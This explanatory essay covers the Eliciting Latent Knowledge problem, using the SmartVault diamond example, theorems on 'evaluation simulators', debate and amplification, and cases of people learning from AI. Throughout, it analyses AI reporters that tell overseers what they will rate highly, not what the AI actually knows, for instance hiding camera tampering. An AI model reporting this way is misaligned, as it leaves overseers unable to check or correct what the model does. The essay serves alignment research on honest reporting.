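# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: helping humans understand, and the AI knowledge they may never learn

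## How was AI help for human overseers meant to reveal what a model knows?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety. They considered future AI systems that choose plans too complicated for people to follow. Such a system could correctly predict that a plan will end badly even though everything a person can observe looks fine. One remedy they considered is using other AI systems to improve people's understanding until they can see the danger themselves.

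### The vault and the question

The running example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has many sensors and actuators, and nobody can operate all the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so the owner leaves that to an AI. The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then compares many action sequences and runs the one whose predicted video this model rates highest.

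Nobody in this arrangement checks the diamond itself. A plan that stops the thief looks no better on camera than one that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, the thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the front of the lens. The thief does not have to outwit the AI, because if good ratings depend only on the picture, the AI is rated as highly for helping him as for catching him.

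More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough planner might get around any set of sensors. They also don't want people to have to keep buying more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes asking the AI instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the diamond is gone, its calculation must include the fake or the hacked camera, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. The paper gives no formal definition of knowledge and works with cases where the word seems clearly to apply. It adds a second output to the network, the *reporter*, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough for the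 overseers to reject the plan, even if they never learned how the trick worked.

### Two reporters that answer alike

The hard part is training the reporter to be honest. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the Alignment Research Center's work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It represents both models as *Bayes nets*, diagrams in which each node is a variable ("Is the diamond in the room?", "What is the voltage on this wire?") and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and for the action sequence, calculates the probabilities of all the other nodes' values, and reads off the second part of the video. The person who labels the training data has a different net. She sees the whole video and the actions, infers the values of her own nodes,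 and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

A reporter could produce its answers in two quite different ways.

The authors want the *direct translator*, which converts the values the predictor has already worked out into values for the person's nodes. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value is what occupies that point, while the person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and checks which of the person's values matches that location.

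The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions. It runs them through a copy of the person's net and gives the answer the person would reach.

Let *x* be the video and the actions, *z* everything else the predictor has inferred, and *h* the person's node for the diamond. The direct translator outputs *f*(*z*), where *f* converts the predictor's nodes to *h*. The human simulator outputs the value of *h* that the person's net makes most probable given *x*. The label comes from the same person, who also sees only *x*, so the simulator matches the label every time, and the translator matches it wherever the label is right.

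| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief walks off with the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens | An obvious photo | No | No | No |
| The thief fakes the picture so well that no person could tell | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |

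Developers can safely train on the cases in the top three rows, where people know what happened. Neither reporter makes any errors on those cases. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, makes many small changes to the network that each reduce its error, so these data don't favour either reporter. If a case like the one in the bottom row gets into the training set with its wrong label, the data favour the simulator because it copies the mistake.

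In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this worry. They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator", because the grader need not be a person, and they call an AI robustly capable if it does its task as well as possible under every change of circumstances. If the grader makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every robustly capable AI is an evaluation simulator. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. The proof of the second result covers any training method that has no preference among AIs that are equally capable on the training cases, but it doesn't show how likely this outcome is. It also assumes that the AI and its developers describe the world using the same variables, which the predictor and the person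 in the vault story do not.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards estimating, from what goes on inside a network, how often it would do something catastrophic, as a staff member explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. People still use the idea of the two reporters when discussing language models. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that the gap between what a model represents and what it reports is real, and cite work in which a model's internal activations predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. Scoring such an experiment requires someone to know the truth already, so the results support the existence of a gap but are much weaker evidence about facts that nobody can check.

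### Builder and breaker

The research in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* takes the form of a game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may then ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is incoherent or implausible. If that doesn't work, the builder has to think of another strategy.

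The breaker does not have to show that the failure is likely, but the failure must be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and "knows" the answer is wrong. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake counts, but replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft.

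Christiano and colleagues adopt this severe standard because they fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement. The standard also has a practical advantage. In *My research methodology*, Christiano argues that one can often think up a single story of how an algorithm fails much faster than one can find out how it behaves in practice. The story can also use simple, extreme cases, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too. He guessed in that essay that there was a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which nobody could tell a plausible failure story.

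"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts that no real neural network will be a tidy Bayes net. It argues that a real network will probably do something like inference in a Bayes net some of the time, among much else, and that it would be odd for an honest reporter to handle the messy case but fail on the tidy one. That seems a good reason to study the tidy case first. But this approach means that a win for the breaker shows only that a strategy could fail in some world that nobody has ruled out.

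### Easy cases, then staged thefts

The natural first strategy is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the actuators, so its plans are simple and any tampering with the camera is obvious. People label the results, and the developers hope that the reporter will keep answering honestly once a stronger AI takes over. They have some reason to hope so, since the predictor has to work out what is happening anyway, and translating that into human terms may well be the easiest way to answer. But the human simulator also gets a perfect score on this training data, which is enough for the breaker to defeat the strategy.

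So the builder instead has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the outcome herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan on 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the picture is genuine. A reporter that imitates the observer answers "yes" where the operator's label is "no", and training pushes it away from imitating the observer.

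The breaker responds by proposing a better simulator. The observer missed flaw 9 only because it didn't occur to her, and she could have followed the plan if the operator had explained it. A reporter could reason with the same human concepts but more thoroughly than any person, checking all hundred flaws in turn. Reasoning perfectly this way would take an impossible amount of computation, so the proposed reporter just does the best it can.

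Could the operator still catch it? The authors think she could do so only with a trick that the predictor misses too. If the predictor correctly forecast a clean picture, it must have found flaw 9, and then a reporter that searches the human net as hard as it can should find the flaw as well. If the predictor missed the flaw, the direct translator gets the answer wrong too and gains no advantage. (This argument skips over some subtleties, as the authors admit.)

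The improved simulator also answers the easy cases correctly, because careful reasoning from human concepts gives the right answers there. Neither strategy rules it out, because every label in both training sets comes from somebody's understanding of the world, and the reporter can use all of that understanding. Labels from many specialists would not rule it out either, since "the human Bayes net" can stand for everyone's combined knowledge.

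The problem arises later, when a more capable AI exploits a fact that nobody knows. Eliciting Latent Knowledge describes a possible attack that uses a property of transistors, based on physics unknown to people, to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent. The predictor would account for the attack and forecast a camera image that shows the diamond even though it is gone. The simulator would consider every explanation available to people, find no sign of tampering, and answer that the diamond is on the pedestal.

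### Teaching the overseers

If the weak point is people's understanding, the builder can try to improve it. People learn about the world by reading, taking classes, weighing arguments and running experiments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls all of this "doing science", while acknowledging that the name is too grand for most of it. At its usual pace, this process might fall far behind an AI that learns very quickly, so the builder proposes using AI assistants to speed it up. The strategy runs as follows.

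1. Developers train assistants that do science alongside people. The assistants propose hypotheses, help to test them, and explain what they find.
2. People absorb the findings. The human Bayes net gains nodes and arrows that it did not have before, for instance for the odd behaviour of those transistors.
3. An operator, still with the assistants' help, uses the larger net to run the vault and to stage attacks that no unaided person could have devised. She might corrupt the camera's memory by way of the transistors.
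4. She labels the outcome. The camera shows a diamond and her label is "no".
5. The developers add cases like this one to the reporter's training data.

The reporter that beat the staged thefts now fails in training. It reasons as well as possible within the old human net, but that net has no node for the transistor effect, so the reporter can't find the attack however long it searches. It answers "yes" and is penalized, while the direct translator avoids the penalty by answering "no", provided that the predictor has itself learned about the effect. Eliciting Latent Knowledge predicts that in practice the assistants would teach people while the vault's AI was still in training, so that people's understanding and the AI's could grow together. It also notes that in practice the procedure could produce an aligned AI, which would then operate the vault instead of the human operator.

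An assistant that misleads people will put falsehoods into the human net, and the operator's labels will then pass them on to the reporter. Eliciting Latent Knowledge points to three proposals from 2018 for avoiding this. Roughly, each trains AI systems only on tasks that can be broken into smaller and smaller tasks, until a person can judge the smallest ones directly.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate the same question in front of a human judge. They take turns making short statements, and each is trained to persuade the judge that it has said the most true and useful things. The judge need not know the subject if lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Irving and his colleagues hope. For example, if one debater recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time.

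*Iterated amplification* gives a person many copies of the model as helpers. In the version tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better helper for the next round. The experiments used five toy computing tasks with a hand-written program in the person's place, so they don't show whether people can split up real problems this way.

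With *recursive reward modelling*, people train an AI on a task they can judge, then use it to help them judge the next AI, which has a harder task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so the user doesn't have to read and assess the whole book unaided. The paper leaves open whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow into larger ones further up the chain.

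Christiano and colleagues know that none of these methods is fully worked out, and they say there may be no workable way to train such assistants safely. For the sake of argument, they assume there is. They grant the builder assistants that are competent at science and describe their results as honestly as they can, given their abilities and the time and resources available. This very large concession is deliberate. Christiano had already spent time on how debate and amplification might go wrong, and had come to think that the worst difficulties remain even when both work as intended. The breaker therefore accepts that the assistants work as intended, and argues that gradient descent may pick up knowledge far more efficiently than people can come to understand it, however good their help.

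## Why could the AI still know things its overseers never learn?

Christiano and colleagues call the breaker's answer "gradient descent is more efficient than science". They argue that helping people understand everything the vault's AI knows may take far more computation than training the AI did, not that people are incapable of understanding it.

### What it costs to explain

Gradient descent gives the predictor whatever net forecasts the videos well, and no step in that process has to make sense to anybody. People, even with excellent assistants, extend their own net only by changes they understand. Human learning has nothing like the tiny numerical adjustments of training, so there is no particular reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. Science may take less effort than training for some kinds of knowledge, but it may take much more for others,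 and the breaker needs only one kind that takes much more.

So an assistant able to teach people everything the vault's AI knows might take much more computation to train than the vault's AI itself. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes into which proteins fold. They compare a more powerful future version with a model that can also explain, step by step, why a given protein takes the shape it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would take significantly more computation to train, but they rely on intuition and give no figures for either model. They also imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, with no guarantee that anyone understands more about these networks than that they predict well.

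Christiano and colleagues want a *competitive* method, one that uses only a little more computation than the *unaligned benchmark*, the AI a developer would train without regard to honesty. Ideally, the extra computation would grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark uses. They fear that if safety is expensive, somebody will build the cheaper system anyway, and they want to remove the economic incentive to do so.

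The same reasoning counts against rewarding the AI during training for using concepts that people can understand. One contributor suggested this in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post announcing a contest for new solutions. A reply pointed out that the neural network that predicts best might be incomprehensible. If so, a developer who insisted on familiar concepts would get a worse predictor and lose out to a rival who didn't. The reply allowed that the idea might work in practice if the predictor were only slightly worse and developers agreed to accept that, but ARC was not looking for a solution of that form.

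"Doing science" stops when the computation budget runs out, leaving people with the best net they could reach by then. One possible reporter reasons as well as it can within exactly that net. It is still a human simulator, but it simulates a better-educated human. As far as the people and their assistants can tell, it answers every question in the training data correctly.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues concede that the builder could undermine the counterexample with a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can learn, but they don't see how the builder would make that argument. Whenever the builder asks whether people could learn about some feature of the world by a given method, the breaker can answer "no", and it is hard to catch him in a contradiction. The counterexample is hard to refute partly because the breaker never has to name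 a fact that the AI learns easily and people lack the resources to learn. The builder's argument would also have to address resources, which the footnote leaves out. If people could learn everything, but only with a thousand times the resources available, the bad reporter would still be a problem.

### A hundred ways to tamper

In an invented example, training the vault's AI takes 100 units of computation and teaches it 100 ways to tamper with the camera. People already know 60 of them. A competitive method allows 10 more units, which the developers use to teach people some of the rest. Of the 40 ways that people don't know, 20 are easy to explain and take 0.5 units each, while the other 20 take 10 units each.

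| Ways of tampering | Cost of teaching them | People know them in the end? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| 61–80 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 units | Yes | No | No |
| 81–100 | 20 × 10 = 200 units | No | No | Yes |

The easy lessons use up the whole budget, and people reach 80. Teaching them everything would take 210 units, more than twice the amount spent on the AI. A developer who did this would spend 310 units in total, compared with 110 for one who stopped at the limit.

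The operator can now stage any of the first 80 attacks, steal the diamond while the camera image looks normal, and label the result correctly. Both reporters match all of these labels. They differ on the 81st attack, where the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal. The developers can't add that case to the training data, because only someone who understands the attack could stage it and label it correctly.

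A somewhat larger budget changes little, because another 10 units would double the spending on lessons but teach people only one more attack. The reporters would then differ on the 82nd attack instead. Meanwhile, the simulator's answers would train the procedure that searches for highly rated plans to avoid the first 80 kinds of tampering, but nothing would train it to avoid the rest.

This objection depends on how steeply the resources needed for each lesson rise. If each of the forty unknown ways took a quarter of a unit to learn, people could learn them all with 10 units, and the strategy would survive. Real knowledge is also less neatly divided than the example suggests. One course on the physics of transistors might be enough to understand a dozen attacks, while a single attack might make sense only to someone who had taken ten courses. Christiano and colleagues have no estimate of the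 real amounts. They don't need one under the rules of their game, but anyone who wants to know how likely the problem is would need one.

### Right in training, wrong elsewhere

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this step from correct labels to a dishonest reporter, so it does not depend on these invented numbers. Their proof uses diagrams of cause and effect that also include the AI's decisions and its reward. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable, given what it observes. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Someone asks whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. The developers can only reward the answer they judge most likely, whether or not it is true.

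Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the evaluator's guess is correct in every training situation but wrong in some situations outside training. Then an AI that aims to report the true answer and an AI that aims to report the evaluator's guess both get full reward throughout training.

Friedl and colleagues first prove a lemma about such ambiguous cases. If the training method may produce any AI that performs optimally in training, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong aim in new situations. They then apply the lemma to the evaluator to prove their theorem that training may produce an evaluation simulator, here an AI that reports *e*. Adding correct labels doesn't help as long as the evaluator still errs on some case they don't cover.

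The theorem assumes that the evaluator errs somewhere, and the cost argument gives a reason it might. In the invented example, the evaluators go wrong at the 81st attack because the budget for lessons ran out at the 80th. If the budget had covered all forty lessons they needed, they would have made no mistakes about tampering and the theorem would not apply. So the proof can't replace the claim about cost.

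The proof also covers an easier situation than the one in the vault, because it assumes shared variables and so sets aside *ontology mismatch*, where the AI's concepts don't match human ones. Friedl and colleagues even give the evaluator a correct model of the world, which they call "overly optimistic". Their evaluator goes wrong only because it can't observe enough. Someone who has never heard of the relevant physics is in a worse position, since she wouldn't know what to look for even with more cameras. The problem appears even under the easier assumptions, which is a little alarming. But the result concerns training methods that depend only on the AI's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal workings.

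### Too costly, never found, or beyond grasp

When people say that humans could never learn what an AI knows, they may mean one of three things. Learning it might take more time and computation than is available. Human inquiry might never arrive at it, even with unlimited time and computation. Or the knowledge might have no form that a person could understand, even if someone presented it to them. The counterexample requires only the first of these to be true.

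Someone asked ARC in the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals* whether the strategy would work with unlimited computation, since the counterexample relies on a limit on computation. The questioner suspected that the problem would remain open even then. The respondent guessed that the strategy would still fail unless somebody developed it a great deal further, but said that the failure was less obvious and the counterexamples were stranger. The respondent raised three doubts about the strategy.

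- The developers would still have a finite set of training data and no scheme for collecting it, so the model might learn something other than what they intended.
- Human inquiry might never work out all the science, no matter how long it went on. The reply framed this in terms of HCH, an idealised form of iterated amplification in which a person can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. A guarantee that such a process eventually figures everything out seemed to the respondent "kind of close" to a solution of ELK itself.
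- Even if the process worked well, goal-directed systems arising inside the computation would probably overtake it, and the respondent was not sure how to prevent that without some form of competitiveness.

Only the doubt about HCH concerns what people can find out. The other two concern whether training would go as planned and stay safe, and they would remain even if people could in principle discover every fact. The respondent called these counterexamples "a bit of a mess" and reasonably preferred crisper ones. None of the three includes an argument that people could never discover some particular truth.

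Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, asked ARC for an example of a strategy that solves ELK and fails only because it makes the AI much less capable. ARC suggested training a model to predict what people would predict, instead of predicting reality, and using science and debate to improve those human predictions. Kaplan clarified that he meant a strategy that would keep working for arbitrarily superhuman AI, even if the loss in capability were very large and kept growing. ARC knew of no such solution. Methods like debate and amplification could perhaps scale without limit, but how far they reach depends on the ability of the assistants, so it is hard to tell whether these methods would only make the AI less capable or would stop working beyond some point. ARC said the problem is still open if people never discover some of the facts that gradient descent discovers.

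ARC also explained why it had put so much weight on the amount of computation a strategy needs. With unlimited computation, the strategies based on doing science "do feel like they work", so the clearest way to show what is wrong with them is to point out how much they would need. ARC also expected a very slow solution to be about as hard to find as a fast one. It emphasized computation partly because it could state that objection clearly, and it suspected that there were others.

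Some people think that some knowledge is beyond human grasp. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that prediction and understanding have split in science. Telescopes and mathematical models once deepened people's understanding of nature, while tools such as neural networks predict well in ways that people increasingly lack the mental capacity to explain. His argument describes present tools and doesn't rule out a better explanation.

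Christiano and colleagues are more guarded. They worry most about models that reflect reality usefully but that people "just don't have the language to talk about easily", for instance because the model reasons from many tangled correlations with no clear hierarchy of parts. They also find more optimistic scenarios plausible. They distinguish discovering a picture of the world from understanding it, since people can sometimes understand what would have been infeasible for them to discover. Suppose that aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code. Working out the rules unaided might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but with the code and a way to watch it run, people might match it to familiar objects within a few years.

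### Laws and intuitions

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020), an essay from the year before the ELK paper, had already addressed what sort of knowledge would be so hard to teach. Christiano called a fact *accessible* if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets checkable facts right would also report this one correctly. All other facts are *inaccessible*. What Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may not be, even if a model relies on a detailed picture of her thoughts to predict her words. Similarly, people can check what a bank statement shows, but how much money is really in the account may be inaccessible.

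Christiano also described the human simulator there, calling it an "instrumental policy" that replaces each question with the question of which answer will satisfy the person doing the training. That substitution may take very little to describe, whereas an honest model needs extra machinery to put its knowledge into words. He also made the competitive argument, comparing people who relied only on accessible facts to a company that made decisions using only numbers it could easily test. The company would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, and he feared that such people would lose out in the same way to AI systems that used everything they knew.

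On one point, the essay makes a stronger claim than the later paper. Christiano expected amplification and debate to eventually run into some inaccessible knowledge that amplification would never produce. In December 2021, Eliciting Latent Knowledge claimed only that producing such knowledge would take too many resources. That claim is easier to defend and still defeats the strategy under the paper's rules.

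Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People there train a network to predict where the planets will appear in the sky. It succeeds, so presumably it has in some sense discovered the law of gravity, but nobody can read that law off its millions of weights. People could also train it to describe what is going on in words. But since they don't know the law themselves, they could only reward descriptions for being short and sounding plausible, so they would get a model that is good at sounding plausible.

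This example illustrates the problem very clearly. It is weaker evidence that teaching people what the AI knows could take more resources than training it, because Newton's laws are short and people found them without a network's help. Christiano had set such cases aside, writing that he was not worried about scientific hypotheses in particular, since they are usually extremely simple. He was much more afraid of knowledge that resembles intuition, such as the sense that one tower of cards is more stable than another. A person asked to justify that sense may be able to say only that it belongs to a large body of intuitions, built up over a long time, with a good record. One good lesson might convey the AI's knowledge of the 81st attack if that knowledge were like a law of physics, but if it were spread over a vast number of small regularities, each useless alone, the lessons could easily take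 more resources than the training did.

One reader of Flint's piece doubted that the network would contain Newton's laws. Ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without any theory of gravity, and a network might do the same. The objection seems right, and it helps explain how science can reach knowledge that prediction alone does not. Newton's theory covers falling objects and the tides as well as the planets, and people looked for something that would explain them all. A network rewarded only for predicting planetary positions doesn't have to find such an explanation. So people may know things that the AI doesn't, and Christiano and colleagues allow for this when they say that either process could be more efficient. But that doesn't make the vault safe, because a single attack that only the AI understands is enough to breach it.

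Flint blamed the practice of searching through a huge space of possible models for one that scores well on some test. Nobody makes chopsticks by producing random shapes and scoring them. He preferred design, in which engineers understand why each part works, and he thought people would have to look inside a model to tell whether it was honest. Christiano agreed that the success of design in other fields was a reason for hope, but replied that search was working far better in AI. Christiano thought AI systems might become good designers one day, and saw it as his job to prepare for the case where they don't.

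Another reader raised a difficulty that better design would not remove. Even if engineers built a system by hand and understood every part of it when they switched it on, it could then read a book and learn things they had not put into the system. They would again have to ask it what it knows.

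## How much have people learned from AI systems that know more than they do?

People have been learning from AI systems that outperform them, and these attempts give some idea of which lessons take little effort to learn. But no experiment on anything like the vault has tested the argument about how much effort such learning takes.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Because AlphaZero learned without human games, it may use ideas that no human player has had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find some of those ideas and teach them to people.

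Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that a weighted sum of the activations measures how strongly a position shows the concept. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines it had explored, and used optimization to look for weights that gave the selected line a higher score at every step while using as few activations as possible. They focused on positions where a stronger version of AlphaZero chose a different move from a weaker one, because any concept that separates the two versions is probably hard.

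This produces many candidates, some of which may be noise or things every strong player knows, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

- **Teachability.** For each concept they collected positions that show it strongly. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose other moves in those positions, trained it on some of them to imitate the final version, and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if this student network improved on the positions it had not seen.
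- **Novelty.** They extracted one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's own games and another from games between strong human players. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns could reproduce it more accurately than the human ones.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked through puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero preferred, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. AlphaZero can't explain its moves in words, so the players had to work out the concepts from the moves.

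| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, which is impressive given how little there is to teach a world champion about chess. The numbers are small, though. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the total improvement eleven puzzles. Every player received the lesson, so there was no comparison group, and some of the gain could have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. After the lesson, three of the four still missed more than half the puzzles. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study "preliminary" and present the result as a proof of concept.

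Even so, the study is evidence against the claim that superhuman knowledge always takes too much effort to teach. A few positions and some moves were apparently enough to convey part of it.

### What the filters removed

Out of every 1,000 candidate concepts, the teachability filter removed 976. The novelty filter removed another six or seven, leaving about 17.

The 97.6% combines concepts that the student network failed to learn with concepts that it already had, so it doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that nobody can teach. Some candidates may not have been real concepts at all, just weights that happened to fit a handful of positions. The student was also a neural network, so its failure to learn something from a few examples is weak evidence of what a grandmaster could do with the same examples and more time.

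The grandmasters' progress is not evidence that people could learn the rest of the chess system's concepts. In the invented example with a hundred ways to tamper with a camera, people could learn numbers 61–80 with little effort, but not 81–100. The chess lessons resemble 61–80 because the researchers picked concepts that were easy to teach. No grandmaster had a lesson on a concept that the student network had failed to learn, so the study didn't test whether chess also has concepts that people can't easily learn.

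The extraction method also favours knowledge that the model represents simply, because it searches for a single direction that involves few activations. It could easily miss the intuition-like knowledge that Christiano feared most, or break it into pieces that are meaningless on their own.

Some evidence suggests that strong chess networks do contain less familiar knowledge. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. This fits the breaker's story that the best predictor need not use human concepts. It doesn't show that the deeper layers would be hard to explain, because an unfamiliar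 concept can still be simple.

### Better models, better teachers?

Unlike AlphaZero, the assistants in the ELK strategy would explain themselves in words. One might hope that their explanations would improve along with their other abilities, so that each lesson would take less effort as the AI's knowledge grew.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this hope in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*. They had 118 people each discuss with a language model how to solve a problem, then carry out the solution alone. Participants could use what they took away from the conversation, but couldn't have the model do the work for them. People paired with models that scored higher on standard tests tended to do better, but the relationship was inconsistent, with some large exceptions. The researchers concluded that developers would have to train models specifically to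 transfer knowledge.

The models are now well out of date, and some people could already solve the problems, so this was closer to ordinary tutoring than to instruction at the edge of human knowledge. The breaker concedes, for the sake of argument, that the assistants explain as well as they can, and this evidence bears mainly on that concession. If explaining is partly a separate skill, developers have to fund it from the same limited budget as the lessons.

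Sometimes people can skip the AI's explanation and look inside the model. In early 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, reported doing this with the biotechnology company Prima Mente, which had built a model called Pleiades that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The researchers found that the model's predictions depended heavily on the lengths of the fragments, and they presented fragment length as a new class of marker for the disease.

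This pattern is the opposite of the opaque biology that Christiano and colleagues imagined. The model needed a lot of data to find it, but a person can learn it from one sentence. The researchers could find it partly because it was short to state and used a quantity that biologists already measure. If the model also relies on thousands of faint correlations that have no name, the same investigation would probably not have revealed them.

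### Hard to find, easy to check

The digital signatures that protect much of the internet depend on elliptic curves, which are equations with carefully chosen numbers in them. A US standard from 2000 listed a set of curves, each with a 20-byte "seed" that determines one of its coefficients. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that gave curves only it could break. The best available story was that an employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had forgotten the exact words.

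In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee didn't mention the joke and that Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the clock time.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the program he wrote himself to check the answer. The program starts the generator at a given second, takes 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed, and discards those that don't yield a valid curve. When started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, it reaches the published seed of P-256, one of the standard curves, on the 1,842nd attempt.

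The program produces all ten seeds on Valsorda's list, which cannot be a coincidence. There are about 63 million seconds in the two years concerned, and the program never takes more than 7,026 attempts to reach a published seed. It would therefore try fewer than 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so the chance of hitting even one particular seed by accident is below one in 10³⁶.

However, nobody fully understands how the NSA chose among the seeds. Valsorda's program accepts 21, but the agency published only ten. He considered several explanations for the missing eleven, including a bug in the original software, and found none that fit well. This gap does not affect his confidence in the seeds' origin, and it barely affects the question of a backdoor. Even someone who could choose the time to the second and pick among the first 16 candidates would have had only about 2³⁰ options, far too few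 for the attack critics had described.

People had failed for more than two decades to find the origin of the seeds, and then learned it almost at once. Anthropic's team claimed the bounty early on 15 October, and Valsorda had published his reimplementation by the evening of the 16th. So the time people need to discover something is a poor guide to the time they need to learn it. The cost argument is about learning with the best available help, and with that help the origin of the seeds was very easy to learn.

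### Correcting the answer key

Physicists recently had a similar experience with answers they had written themselves. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that they gave the problems to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which appeared to get nearly 90% right. When they showed it the human solutions to the others and asked where it had gone wrong, it replied that the humans had made the mistakes. It was right, and its true score was 49 out of 50.

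So roughly five of the fifty official answers were wrong. Using the official answers as training labels would have penalized the model for being correct and rewarded it for reproducing the experts' errors, as in the vault example when the thief fakes the picture perfectly. The physicists avoided this because they could follow the corrections. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty answers, told Kagan-Kans that he now runs one of his old papers through the model every day, and that it nearly always finds something to point out.

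This offers some encouragement for the strategy of teaching the overseers. An AI explained what the experts had missed, and they learned it easily. But they already had all the concepts they needed. The errors were slips in familiar kinds of calculation, more like the flaw in the camera's software that nobody had thought of than the unknown physics of transistors.

### A proof that a computer accepted

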